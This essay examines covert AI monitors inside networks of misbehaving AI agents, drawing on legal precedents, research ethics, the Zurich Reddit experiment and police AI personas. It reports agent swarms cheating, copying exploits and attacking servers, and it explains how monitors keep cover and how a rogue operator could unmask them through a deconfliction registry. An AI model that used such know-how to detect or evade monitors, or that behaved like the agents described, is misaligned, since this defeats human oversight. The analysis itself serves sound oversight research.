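Suppose ninety-nine agents have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others an agent must see acting before it joins. At first nobody acts, because even the most willing agent is waiting for one other. If a monitor then pretends to act, the agent with a threshold of 1 joins. The agent with a threshold of 2 now sees two participants and joins too. This continues until all ninety-nine agents have joined.

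In symbols, let *A* be the number of agents already acting, *m* the number of monitors that pretend to, and *F*(*x*) the number of agents with a threshold of *x* or less. In the next round, the number acting is

*A*′ = *F*(*A* + *m*)

Here *F*(*x*) = *x* for every *x* up to 99. *A* stays at zero without a monitor, but with one monitor it grows by 1 each round and reaches 99 after 99 rounds.

The monitor caused all ninety-nine agents to act, but this would be hard to see from inside the network. The agent with a threshold of 50 saw forty-nine real participants and one fake, so anyone who read its reasoning would probably blame its peers.

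The result assumes that every agent sees everyone who acts and can't tell that the monitor is pretending. It also assumes that thresholds stay fixed, nobody objects, and there is enough time for all the rounds. The assumption that the thresholds form an unbroken sequence is particularly fragile. If the agent with a threshold of 5 becomes slightly more cautious and waits for six others, the first four agents still join, but the group stops at five participants, including the monitor, because none of the remaining agents will act at five.

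| Agents that end up acting | No monitor | One monitor | Two monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds 1 to 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| The same, but one agent waits for six instead of five | 0 | 4 | 99 |

A second monitor fills the gap, so two monitors can cause a cascade that neither would cause alone.

The example shows only that such an outcome is possible. If each agent's threshold were a random whole number from 1 to 99, a single monitor would set off all ninety-nine agents only about 2.7% of the time. About 37% of the time, nobody would follow the monitor because no agent would have a threshold of 1. If the network in the original example also contained one ordinary agent that acted unprompted, the other ninety-nine would follow that agent anyway, and the monitor would make no difference to the outcome.

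A cascade can stop for other reasons too. An agent that waits for sixty others to act will never join if it can see only five. A warning may raise thresholds, and an agent that checks the monitor's claim may find that the monitor did nothing. If agents can change their minds, exposing the monitor could undo the cascade. The last agent to join would see only ninety-eight others and stop, then the next would stop, and so on back to the first. Even then, an agent couldn't take back an exploit that others had already copied.

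Real agents probably respond to more than the number of cheaters. Some in the DeepMind swarm began cheating after they saw others cheat without consequence, so one unpunished example may have mattered more to them than how many had cheated. An investigator would have to measure how agents respond to their peers before using this model to predict anything.

### When monitors meet monitors

If several organisations watch the same network, their monitors may end up watching one another. Marx notes that secret agents have occasionally spied on and provoked one another without knowing that the others were also agents. Undercover agents on opposing sides apparently played an important part in the violent split in the Black Panthers. Three of the five people who ran the American Communist Party in the early 1960s were reportedly informants.

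Two AI monitors could easily escalate each other's behavior. One might post vague approval of an attack to fit in. The other takes the post seriously and offers to look for a target, hoping to draw its author out. The first now has an apparently dangerous member to investigate, so it offers a password to keep the conversation going. Each has escalated in response to the other's cover, and ordinary agents see two committed members preparing an attack.

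Each monitor's conclusion could be quite reasonable on the evidence it has. Say it starts out thinking that any given member has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that dangerous members are five times as likely as others to write such a post. After one post, the probability rises to 36%. After two, if it treats them as independent evidence, it reaches 74%:

(0.1 × 25) / (0.1 × 25 + 0.9) ≈ 0.74

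A monitor that imitates a dangerous member is just as likely to write such a post as a sincere member, and should do so if its cover is good, so it is a mistake to assume that the author is sincere. If two operators have monitors in the same network, they may compare reports and agree about how dangerous the network is, even though each monitor's reports mostly describe the other monitor.

### Deconfliction

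Police try to prevent such encounters through deconfliction, which means checking that separate undercover operations are not targeting each other. Before an operation, American officers enter its time, its place and the people it concerns in a shared database. If two entries overlap, the system alerts the supervisors, who talk to each other and change their plans. Without such a check, officers can mistake each other for criminals. In Detroit in 2017, officers from one precinct ordered two supposed drug dealers to the ground, but the two were undercover officers from another precinct, and a fight broke out.

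An organisation that runs several AI monitors could do the same with an internal list of networks, account names and dates. When two entries overlapped, it could withdraw one monitor, or keep both and tell the analysts to exclude each monitor's conduct from the other's findings. It would probably be better not to tell the monitors, since they might then treat each other differently and expose both.

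Coordination is harder between organisations. Ten organisations would need forty-five arrangements to check with one another in pairs, or one registry they all trusted. Companies may not want competitors to know which networks they are watching, and police may have legal reasons to keep an investigation secret. A leak from the registry could expose every monitor listed in it.

The operator of a misbehaving network could exploit even a well-protected registry by posing as a monitoring organisation, entering all the network's members as supposed monitors, and seeing which ones produced a match. Cryptographic methods can let two parties find the entries they share without revealing the rest, but they don't stop someone from submitting false ones. The registry would have to verify who runs each account before comparing entries, and might tell supervisors only that another monitor was present,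 not which account it was using. Withholding the account would reduce the risk of exposure, but supervisors would know less about whose conduct to discount.

Deconfliction also works only among operators who take part. An intelligence service is unlikely to register its monitors with a foreign company, so an operator could never conclude from a search that finds no other monitors that its own is the only one.

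### Authorised crime

Britain's *Covert Human Intelligence Sources (Criminal Conduct) Act 2021* allows certain public bodies to authorise criminal conduct by informants and undercover officers. These bodies include the police, the intelligence services and regulators such as the Food Standards Agency. An authorisation makes the conduct lawful, which protects the agent from prosecution and, in general, from civil claims.

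The official who grants the authorisation must believe that the conduct is proportionate and that it is necessary to protect national security, to prevent or detect crime or disorder, or in the interests of the country's economic well-being. The official must also consider whether lawful conduct could achieve the same thing. The body must notify a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees such powers, within seven days, but doesn't need the judge's approval first. Stricter rules apply to sources who are children or vulnerable adults. The *Revised CHIS Code of Practice* (2022) requires public bodies to have regard to it, whatever their internal guidance says.

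Critics objected most to the law's lack of express limits on which crimes officials could authorise. In joint evidence with other groups, CAJ (2020), a human rights organisation in Northern Ireland, pointed out that the rules in the United States and Canada did set such limits. The bill did not expressly rule out murder, torture or sexual offences. The government relied on the Human Rights Act as a safeguard, but CAJ noted that the government did not believe the Act applied to abuses by its agents.

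Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights also wanted a ban on authorising serious offences, on the Canadian model. The government rejected this in its reply, printed in the committee's *Second Special Report of Session 2019–21* (2021). Ministers argued that criminals could use a published list of forbidden crimes to test suspected informants by asking them to commit one.

The strength of that argument depends on how often ordinary members refuse. Suppose that 1% of the agents in a network are monitors, and that a monitor always refuses to leak a stolen password. If 20% of the other agents also refuse, an agent that refuses has about a 5% chance of being a monitor. If only 1% of them refuse, the chance is about 50%. Many language models already refuse harmful requests, so in most networks a monitor could probably have firm limits without standing out. It would stand out in a network where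 nearly everyone has agreed to misbehave, which is also where an operator would most want a monitor.

### Who could authorise an AI monitor to do harm

The 2021 Act does not seem to cover an AI monitor. British law defines a covert human intelligence source as a person who forms or uses a relationship with another person for a covert purpose, but the monitor and the agents it watches are not people. It is unclear whether an officer could get authorisation for what a monitor does on the officer's behalf.

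Private operators can legally authorise much less than police or intelligence agencies can. The owner of a system can let a monitor damage that system, so OpenAI could have allowed a monitor to break rules inside its own test environment. It could not have authorised an attack on Hugging Face, even to find out what OpenAI's agents were planning. In the United States, the main federal law against hacking exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work but has no similar exemption for researchers.

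Even a monitor run by police often couldn't wait for an official to decide what it may do. The official would have to approve kinds of conduct in advance, with limits that the software enforces, and the monitor would have to refuse anything else, even if refusing might expose it.

An operator could avoid some of this by faking the harm, such as by offering the group a supposedly stolen key that opens only a decoy. The RCMP did much the same when it made Nuttall and Korody's explosives harmless. That protected the public from the bombs, but the couple still went from talking about an attack to carrying one out. In a network of agents, a fake key could likewise lead the other agents to start using real ones.

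## Consent: who is deceived and who could agree

A decoy is a lie even if it prevents harm, and a covert monitor has to keep lying for as long as it stays in the network. The agents it deceives work for operators, carry information about people who may never have heard of the network, and often write on pages that belong to someone else. One of these parties agreeing to the monitor does not mean the others have agreed.

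### The four parties

| Party | What consent would have to cover | Who could give it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of the watched agents | Observation of their agents, lies told to those agents, and whatever this costs in money, time and secrets | The user of a personal agent; in an organisation, someone with authority over the agents |
| People whose words or data pass through the network | Reading, keeping and publishing what concerns them | Each person, or a guardian |
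| Owners of the sites used | An undisclosed account, its posts and its use of the server | The owner, or an administrator with that power |
| The agents themselves | Being deceived and studied | Possibly nobody |

Operators have an obvious claim to be asked for consent, because deceiving an agent can spoil its task or reveal its operator's secrets. The researchers who contacted the agents on Tencent Cloud asked one which programs were running in its sandbox. The information belonged to Tencent, but the agent had to decide whether to release it, and it declined.

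Finding the right person to ask can be hard too. A person close to Tencent, cited by 岳, says the agents belonged to an evaluation team separate from the one that develops the Hunyuan models. The sandbox's name suggested a link to Hunyuan, so an investigator seeking permission might well have asked the wrong team. The researchers sent Tencent a list of questions but got no official reply, FintecDaily reports.

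An operator can lose much of its claim to be asked for consent. If its agents are breaking into a company's servers, the company doesn't need the operator's permission to find out what they are doing. But this applies only to the agents involved in the attack, and a monitor may not know which those are until it has joined the network.

The people whose data pass through a network are the hardest to ask for consent, since a monitor usually has to read about them to find out who they are. Agents that run on OpenClaw keep a profile of their user, and they may also handle email from people who write to that user. An operator can agree to share its own data but not its customers'. Under European data protection law, an organisation can sometimes rely on a legitimate interest instead of consent, but it normally still has to tell people that it holds their data.

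A site's owner can let a monitor open an account and post. The German wiki's administrator might have welcomed help tracking the agents, but could not have consented for the wiki's human readers.

Getting every operator's consent quickly becomes impractical as a network grows. If a network has twenty operators and each independently has a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The monitor can't leave out a refusing operator's agents, because they will still see what the monitor posts on the shared board.

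### Platform terms and delegated consent

Some researchers have treated acceptance of a platform's terms as consent. In January 2012, Facebook changed the mix of emotional posts that 689,003 users saw, to test whether moods spread between people. When Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014, they wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's data use policy. The journal soon published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of a way to opt out. Reporters found that Facebook had added the word "research" to the policy only after the experiment.

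Terms of service are an even weaker basis for consent to a covert monitor. A user who lets a platform read messages has not agreed that a stranger may lie to them. Many sites also forbid fake or automated accounts, so the monitor might be breaking the terms it relied on. On a site for agents, the operator may never have seen the terms, because the agent accepted them when it signed up.

A more interesting argument, based on delegation, is that an agent may consent for its operator when it answers a monitor's question. An operator that sends an agent to deal with strangers should expect some of them to be dishonest, and it leaves the agent to decide what to tell them. Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024) gives this argument some support. In that case, a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay for wrong information that its website chatbot had given a customer about bereavement fares.

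But an operator can be responsible for what its agent says without having agreed to what others do to it. The law generally lets a representative bind someone only within the authority that person gave or appeared to give them. An agent sent to look up zoo entrances can ask for map data, and perhaps explain why it needs them, but nobody authorised it to enrol its operator in a study. Its agreement would also be worth little if the monitor had lied about who was asking, since consent covers only what the person giving it understood.

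An operator could instead agree in advance to being deceived. US rules on research with human subjects similarly exempt some brief, harmless experiments that mislead adults, as long as the adults agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them. The operators of a shared network could agree that a monitor may join at some point in the next year and may lie about what it is. They would know the risk but not the date or the account name. If they told their agents to be careful all year, though, the monitor would see only careful agents.

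### The argument over disguised observation

Sociologists argued about much of this in the 1960s. In *A Comment on Disguised Observation in Sociology* (1967), Kai Erikson considered it unethical for researchers to misrepresent what their research is about, or to misrepresent who they are to enter a private setting otherwise closed to them. He did not object to people who studied a group they already belonged to.

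Erikson's main argument was that disguised research exposes people to risks they haven't agreed to take. A study can hurt people in ways the researcher can't foresee. Volunteers at least know something of the risk, but a researcher who harms people without asking them is much like a doctor who experiments on patients without their consent. Erikson also thought that disguised research would turn people against sociologists, that it put an unfair strain on the students who did most of it, and that researchers could not tell how much the disguise had altered their data. *When Prophecy Fails* was one of the studies he had in mind, but nobody could check the researchers' notes until decades later.

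Norman Denzin replied in *On the Ethics of Disguised Observation* (1968) that sociologists may observe anyone in any setting, as long as their purpose is scientific and they do no unnecessary harm. He pointed out that open research can hurt people too, and doubted that anyone could draw a firm line between private and public settings. In his view, everyone presents a different self to different people, so it was unclear which identity a disguised observer was misrepresenting.

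Denzin was right that every fieldworker holds something back, but this doesn't excuse much. People expect acquaintances to be selective about what they reveal, but not to make up a dream about a flood to meet them. His point about identity is even weaker for an AI monitor, because its operator writes its persona and knows exactly which parts are false.

One of Erikson's worries is also more serious with AI. News of one group's bad experience with a sociologist took time to reach another group, but agents can read a report as soon as it is published, and their operators can tell them to refuse all such contact.

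Laud Humphreys's *Tearoom Trade* (1970) shows how a fairly modest disguise can lead to a much more dangerous one. Humphreys studied men who met for anonymous sex in public toilets in an American city, at a time when police arrested people for it. He acted as a lookout, which gave him a reason to be there without joining in. He told a dozen of the men that he was a researcher and interviewed them openly. To learn about others, he wrote down their number plates and got their names and addresses from official records. About a year later, he changed his hair, clothes and car and interviewed fifty of them at home, telling them the interviews were part of a health survey.

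More than half of the men Humphreys traced were married and living with their wives. His defenders argue that findings like this undermined harmful stereotypes, and no man is known to have been exposed because of the study. But he kept a list that the men did not know about, and it could have led to them losing their jobs, marriages and freedom. He later conceded that he had put them in more danger than he realised at the time.

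The home interviews are much harder to defend than the role of lookout. The men knew that a stranger in a public toilet might see them, but had no reason to think he would find out where they lived. An AI monitor could also trace people, and with far less effort. Posts on an agents' message board may be public, but a monitor that combined them with account names, user profiles and leaked keys might identify the people behind the agents within minutes.

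American rules do let researchers work without consent in some cases. Under federal regulations known as the Common Rule, an ethics board can waive consent if all of these conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably do without it.
- The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
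- The researchers give people further information afterwards, where appropriate.

Humphreys's home interviews would almost certainly fail the first condition. A monitor on an agents-only forum might meet all five, or might not need a waiver at all, because the Common Rule protects living people, not agents. But the review board has to decide before the monitor starts, when nobody knows whether an agent will pass the monitor somebody's medical questions. The rule mainly covers research that the federal government conducts or supports, so a company that infiltrates agent networks with its own money can ignore the rule unless it has promised to follow it.

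### The experiment on r/changemyview

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich covertly placed AI participants in r/changemyview, a human discussion group on Reddit, to learn how persuasive AI could be there. People in the group post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

The bots posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Their invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, one model guessed details such as the poster's age and politics from earlier posts, and another used those details to tailor the argument. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*,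 notes that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them.

iAfrica describes a draft of the findings. Judging by how often a reply led someone to mark a changed view, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The researchers also wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This suggests that an AI participant can keep its cover among people fairly easily, at least in short written exchanges where a human checks every message.

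The researchers deceived their models as well as the users. According to iAfrica, they falsely told the models that Reddit users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, presumably because the models might otherwise have refused. A refusal would have been a useful warning about the same problem the moderators later complained about. The operator of a covert monitor could also be tempted to lie to the model to prevent a refusal.

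The researchers informed the group's moderators only after the experiment. In a message quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". The moderators told the community in late April 2025.

The moderators filed a formal complaint with the university and demanded that the results stay unpublished, according to BGR. They objected to the invented identities and to experiments on people who had not agreed to them. They also wrote that the ethics committee had approved a different kind of argument, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without going back to it. They pointed out that OpenAI had used downloaded threads from the same group to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting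 on the group's members.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning. At first the university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university said the results would not be published and it was investigating how the researchers had conducted the study.

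The comparison with OpenAI weakens the researchers' case, because it suggests that they could have measured persuasion without deceiving anyone on the site. Downloaded threads don't show whether people would notice bots in ordinary use, but volunteers who knew that some replies came from AI could have helped answer much of that question. The university's approval didn't replace consent either, because an ethics committee can decide that a study is acceptable without people's agreement but can't agree for them. Reddit and the moderators could have permitted the accounts, but they couldn't have consented for a user who was arguing with a bot posing as an assault survivor.

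### What people risk by trusting an undercover officer

Police don't need a suspect's consent to work undercover, but courts disagree about how much a person risks by trusting someone.

In the United States, the speaker bears nearly all the risk that a listener is an informant. In Hoffa v. United States (1966), the union leader Jimmy Hoffa had talked about bribing jurors in front of Edward Partin, a local union official who was reporting to federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches does not cover a wrongdoer's mistaken belief that a confidant will keep quiet. In United States v. White (1971), the informant carried a hidden radio transmitter so that agents could listen. Four justices reasoned that an informant who may repeat a conversation or write it down may also transmit it, and a fifth agreed with the result on other grounds.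 Justice Harlan dissented because he thought people would speak less freely if anyone they talked to might be broadcasting to the police.

The Supreme Court of Canada came closer to Harlan's view in R. v. Duarte (1990). Police had rented a flat for an informer and hidden recording equipment in a wall. The informer and an undercover officer agreed to the recording, but Duarte, who discussed a cocaine deal there, did not know about it. The court held that the police needed a judge's authorisation. Anyone who speaks takes the risk that the listener will repeat what they say, but the court considered this quite different from the risk that the state is making a permanent record. The judges still admitted the recording because the police had relied in good faith on the law at the time.

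Duarte bears directly on AI monitors, because software that reads and writes text can easily keep every word. But the protection is weaker online. In R. v. Mills (2019), a Canadian police officer posed as a 14-year-old girl, exchanged messages with a man and took screenshots of them. The court found no violation of the man's rights, and some judges reasoned that anyone who writes messages knows that messages leave a record.

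All of these people had chosen whom to talk to, but a person whose agent confides in a covert monitor may not even know that the conversation happened. An American court could rule that anyone who sends out an agent accepts the risk that it will trust the wrong stranger, or that Hoffa doesn't apply because the person never confided in anyone. No court seems to have decided this yet.

Some deception goes beyond any risk people can fairly be expected to take. Mark Kennedy, a British police officer, began infiltrating environmental groups in 2003 under the name Mark Stone. He had a sexual relationship of more than a year with Kate Wilson, an activist who did not know he was an officer. In 2021 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about covert surveillance, ruled that the police had violated five of her human rights, including her right not to suffer degrading treatment.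 It found that other officers knew about the relationship, chose not to know, or negligently missed obvious signs of it. In 2022 it awarded her about £229,000.

The police had authorised Kennedy's deployment, but the tribunal found that the authorisations were far too broad to justify the intrusion. So official permission for undercover work, like permission for informants to commit crimes, doesn't justify everything the operation does to people. An AI monitor can't do everything Kennedy did, but if it spent months as a lonely person's closest confidant to learn what that person's agent was doing, it would cause some of the same kinds of harm.

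### AI personas sold to American police

American police departments near the Mexican border have paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for software designed to win people's trust. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* draws on dozens of public records requests about the software, Overwatch, which is made by the New York company Massive Blue. The company's presentation describes "lifelike virtual agents" that infiltrate criminal networks and talk to suspects through text messages and social media. The intended targets included suspected drug and human traffickers, but also "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists.

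Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots* describes how Overwatch scans social media for possible suspects and then contacts them under an invented identity. One persona is Jason, a shy 14-year-old boy whose family comes from Ecuador. Another is a 25-year-old woman in Michigan with Yemeni parents, who speaks the right dialect of Arabic and can use the encrypted messaging app Signal.

Asking the people these personas contact for consent would reveal the operation. In a democracy, elected representatives can partly make up for this by deciding on the public's behalf which methods the police may use. That didn't work in Pinal County, Arizona. Kevin Cavanaugh, then one of the supervisors responsible for the county's money, asked the chief deputy to explain the program the county was paying for, but the deputy refused to go into detail because of "trade secrets".

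The sheriff said Pinal County had made no arrests after six months and nearly half a million dollars, though it was following a lead on an arson. Massive Blue would not say which departments used Overwatch or how many arrests it had led to, because it did not want to put investigations and victims at risk. Little seems to have become public since August 2025.

Secrecy about current suspects is reasonable, but it is much harder to justify secrecy about how many people the personas have contacted, how many were suspects, and whether the police keep complete records of the conversations. Criminal Legal News, for example, has raised the concern that a persona could end up talking to a trafficking victim instead of a trafficker, or that detectives could leave out messages that don't suit their case.

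### The duty to disclose in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act would be a clear legal obstacle for a private company that used such personas in the European Union. It requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a later regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but did not change the substance of the disclosure duties.

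The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists agents among the systems covered. The Commission's more detailed guidelines (2026), summarised in Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, are not binding but are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the law. The duty to disclose applies only if the contact is direct, happens in real time or close to it, and involves a person and not just another machine. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, sets out similar conditions. The provider must build the disclosure into the system so that it appears at first contact. An agent that acts autonomously must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

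A monitor that talks only to other agents therefore seems to fall outside Article 50, even if it seriously misleads their operators. But it often can't tell whether a person is involved. Eve Washington, for example, approved every message her bot posted on Moltbook. According to Conventus Law, a May 2026 draft of the guidelines said that if a provider could not reliably tell whether its agent would meet a person, the agent had to disclose that it was AI wherever such contact was reasonably foreseeable. On a public wiki, such contact would be foreseeable almost everywhere.

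Disclosing that it is an AI would do little harm to a monitor's cover among other AI agents. Its cover depends on hiding whom it works for, so the requirement to name whom it represents threatens that cover much more.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes two exceptions to the duty. One applies where it is obvious that the system is AI, as it probably would be on a site that only agents can join. The other covers systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, as long as it safeguards other people's rights. European police could therefore use a persona like Jason if their national law allowed it. ava, a blogger who criticised the draft guidelines, warned that this exception lets chatbots pose as real people, and thought that security companies might benefit too. The warning about police is justified, but a security company would also need a law that authorises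 what it does, and a contract with a client wouldn't be enough.

Outside researchers have no such exception. But the Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which might exempt a monitor built for a single study. This exemption less clearly covers a commercial agent given new instructions, which is what most researchers would probably use.

### Honesty towards the agents

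Whether anyone can wrong an agent by lying to it depends partly on what agents are. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have interests of their own, and that companies should prepare for this. If an agent has interests, a lie can harm them. Some Kantian philosophers would object even to a harmless lie, because it uses someone's own reasoning to make them serve a purpose they might have rejected.

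Sceptics reply that nobody has shown that a language model experiences anything. An agent that thanks a stranger or protests at a trick may only be producing the kind of text that its training rewarded. Sceptics can add that safety testing depends on deception. Developers routinely put models into invented situations, because they can't safely test whether a model would sabotage a power station by giving it access to a real one. If every such test wrongs a model, people's safety depends on an enormous number of wrongs, and few people who worry about AI welfare want to end the tests.

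This reply doesn't answer the argument that deception damages later trust, because that argument doesn't depend on whether agents feel anything. In early 2025, Greenblatt and Fish tried to deal honestly with a Claude model by offering it compensation if it revealed that it objected to its training, and afterwards gave $2,000 to causes in line with the model's wishes. In its constitution for Claude (2026), a document about the character and conduct it wants from its models, Anthropic accepts artificial test scenarios but hopes to find ways for Claude to trust the company when it matters.

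A small lie from a stranger probably does less damage to this trust than a false promise from a developer, because models already know that strangers on the internet lie. A monitor would do more damage if it claimed to speak for the developer or made a promise its operator didn't intend to keep. *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* suggests a commitment not to eliminate the agents that take the bait. That could give agents a reason to cooperate once caught, but they would first hear of it from people who had just deceived them. They would have little reason to believe it unless someone had already kept such a promise in public.

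It is also unclear what would count as an agent's consent. One session might agree to something that another session of the same model refuses, and a slightly different question could change the answer. Developers could train a model to agree to anything. Consent would also be hard to carry forward, because a session that agreed to a study may end before the study begins.

Refusals are easier to respect. Eicher and colleagues asked the Tencent Cloud agents to share information about their environment only "if you are willing". The service was also less deceptive than it might have been, since it delivered real map data and a Claude agent did help run it. But the researchers hid their own role in running it and what they hoped to learn. The agents could decline individual questions, but that did not amount to consent to the study as a whole.

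Eicher and colleagues also asked AI models for feedback. This kind of consultation has a precedent in medicine. American rules allow some trials of emergency treatments on patients who are too ill to consent, but only if researchers first consult the communities the patients are likely to come from. The consultation can reveal objections while researchers can still change the plan, though it isn't a form of consent.

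Consultation could in one respect work better for AI than in medicine, because a developer can ask a copy of the model it plans to deceive. The Swarmchasers could not do this because they did not know for certain which models they were talking to. Even a copy's answer would partly reflect how its developer trained it to discuss such questions, so an objection should probably count for more than an approval.

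## Rules for a monitor that takes part, and the open alternatives

A covert monitor can rarely get consent from everyone it deceives, so other rules have to limit what it does. Courts have spent sixty years working out what an informant may say to someone who already faces charges, which is a closely related problem.

### Listening and eliciting

Elicitation means drawing out a statement by questions or pressure, rather than just hearing it. It was the deciding issue in Massiah v. United States (1964). Winston Massiah was out on bail, facing drug charges. His co-defendant had secretly agreed to help the government and let agents hide a radio transmitter in his own car. Massiah talked freely in the car while an agent listened from nearby. The US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not use his words, because the government had deliberately elicited them from a charged man without his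 lawyer present.

In United States v. Henry (1980), the FBI told a paid informant in the same jail as Billy Henry, an accused bank robber, not to question Henry about the robbery or start a conversation about it. The Supreme Court still found that the government had elicited Henry's statements, because the informant was paid only if he produced useful information, Henry thought he was an ordinary prisoner, and the two had talked. In the Court's view, the government had created a situation likely to make Henry incriminate himself.

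The Court gave the police more leeway in Kuhlmann v. Wilson (1986). Police put an informant in a cell with Joseph Wilson, who was accused of a robbery and killing at a taxi garage, and told the informant to listen without asking questions. The cell overlooked the garage. When Wilson gave an innocent explanation, the informant remarked that it didn't sound too good. Some days later, after a visit from his brother, Wilson confessed to the informant. Six of the nine justices allowed the confession as evidence. They held that a defendant must show that the police and their informant did something, beyond merely listening, designed to draw out the statement. Justice Brennan, dissenting, thought the remark and the choice of cell met that test.

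These cases protect a defendant's right to a lawyer once charges exist. Before that, American police may ask almost anything. In Illinois v. Perkins (1990), an undercover officer asked a prisoner whether he had ever killed anyone, and the Court admitted the answer because nobody had yet charged him with the murder he described. AI agents have no lawyers, so the legal protection doesn't carry over. The distinction between unprompted statements and replies is still useful, because what an agent says unprompted is better evidence of how the network behaves without a monitor.

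Kuhlmann is probably too lenient a standard for monitors. Other agents generate their next messages from text that includes what the monitor writes, so even a passing remark about a weak excuse could substantially change what they say. Henry is the more useful precedent because it shows that telling an informant to be passive isn't enough if his pay depends on results. The same applies to a monitor whose training rewarded it for producing reports.

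This suggests that a monitor may answer what others ask and do a member's ordinary work, but should not be the first to mention the misconduct it is looking for. It also should not ask again after a refusal, or comment on an answer in a way that invites a fuller one. If a remark is borderline, a developer with access to the agents can rerun the conversation many times from just before that point, both with the remark and with a neutral one in its place, to see whether the admission of misconduct depends on the remark.

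### Confessions to a staged gang

In a "Mr. Big" operation, undercover Canadian police officers recruit a suspect into a fake criminal gang, pay him for small jobs, and eventually introduce him to a boss who asks about his past crimes.

Nelson Hart's three-year-old twin daughters drowned in a Newfoundland lake in 2002. Police suspected him but had too little evidence to charge him. In 2005 they ran a four-month operation with 63 staged scenarios and paid him more than $15,000. Hart was poor and isolated, and the officers became his closest friends. When the boss asked about the girls, Hart first said he had had a seizure. The boss called this a lie, and Hart then said he had killed them.

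In R. v. Hart (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada excluded the confession and ruled that any confession from such an operation is inadmissible unless the prosecution shows that its value as evidence outweighs the prejudice it causes. The prejudice arises because the jury also hears that the defendant was keen to join a gang. Judges look at the pressures and rewards, the length of the operation and the suspect's vulnerability. They then look for confirmation, such as details the police had not made public or new physical evidence. Hart's accounts were inconsistent and nothing confirmed them. The Court allowed the confession in R. v. Mack (2014), which is unrelated to the 1988 entrapment case of the same name. Mack had led officers to a fire pit that contained the victim's remains and shell casings from a gun in Mack's flat.

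Readers of a monitor's report should presume that an agent's admission to the monitor proves nothing until evidence that the monitor didn't supply confirms it. The more the monitor did to obtain the admission, the more confirmation they should ask for. An agent may invent a break-in to impress someone, but the target's server records will show whether anyone got in.

Knowing a secret detail does less to confirm an agent's account than a person's. The judges in Hart could ask which details the police had kept out of the newspapers. But an agent may have read the detail in a shared file or on a web page minutes earlier, as the Tencent Cloud agent that named its sandbox may have done.

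### From entry to disclosure

The speech and weight rules cover what happens inside a conversation, but an operation also needs rules for before it starts and after it ends. No law or standard sets these out for AI monitors, so the rules below are inferences from the human cases and the incidents of 2026.

#### Grounds for entry

Before a monitor enters a network, its operator should write down which misconduct it suspects, in which channel, and on what evidence. Otherwise, the operator can join whichever network is easiest to enter and later treat whatever it finds as what it was looking for. The evidence should not come from another monitor, for much the same reason that Canadian police need reasonable suspicion before they offer someone a chance to commit a crime. The operator should also run a deconfliction check before the monitor enters.

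The record is private, so it does not expose the monitor, but writing it causes delay, which can be serious. On the board behind the Hugging Face attack, messages began on the evening of 8 July and peaked on 11 July, according to Redwood Research. An operator that needed a week to write up its grounds would have finished after the peak. It could prepare for this by agreeing in advance what evidence would be enough for common kinds of misconduct.

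#### Independent approval

Someone who gains nothing from the findings should approve the operation, and should be able to ask why an open method wouldn't work. The approval should cover the monitor's actual instructions and expire on a fixed date, and any change of method should need new approval. One of the moderators' complaints about the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment was that the researchers had changed their method without getting new approval.

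Every extra person who knows a monitor's account name could leak it. The approver doesn't need the name at first and could keep it sealed unless someone complains. Approval also makes a monitor more rigid. If it may do only what the approver has seen, it will sometimes have to turn down a harmless but unexpected request, and a member that often turns down such requests becomes noticeable.

#### Limits on what it may contribute

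A monitor should not contribute anything that helps with the misconduct, or anything else the group couldn't easily get from another member. That rules out working exploits, passwords, recruits and praise for breaking the rules. It allows ordinary task work, small talk, and honest objections of the kind other members make. The rule is meant to prevent what happened in Camden, where the FBI's informant taught the raiders most of what they needed to know.

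Capping how much a monitor writes also helps. A monitor that posts no more than a typical member has less influence, and the cap doesn't weaken its cover because typical members don't stand out.

How far a contribution can spread also matters. Eicher and colleagues found no evidence that the agents on Tencent Cloud were coordinating in real time, so they called them a fleet rather than a swarm. The map data the researchers gave one agent was therefore unlikely to reach the others. On the German wiki, all the agents could have read an answer posted for one of them. Any monitor could also ask agents to leave secrets out of their replies, as the researchers did, with almost no risk to its cover.

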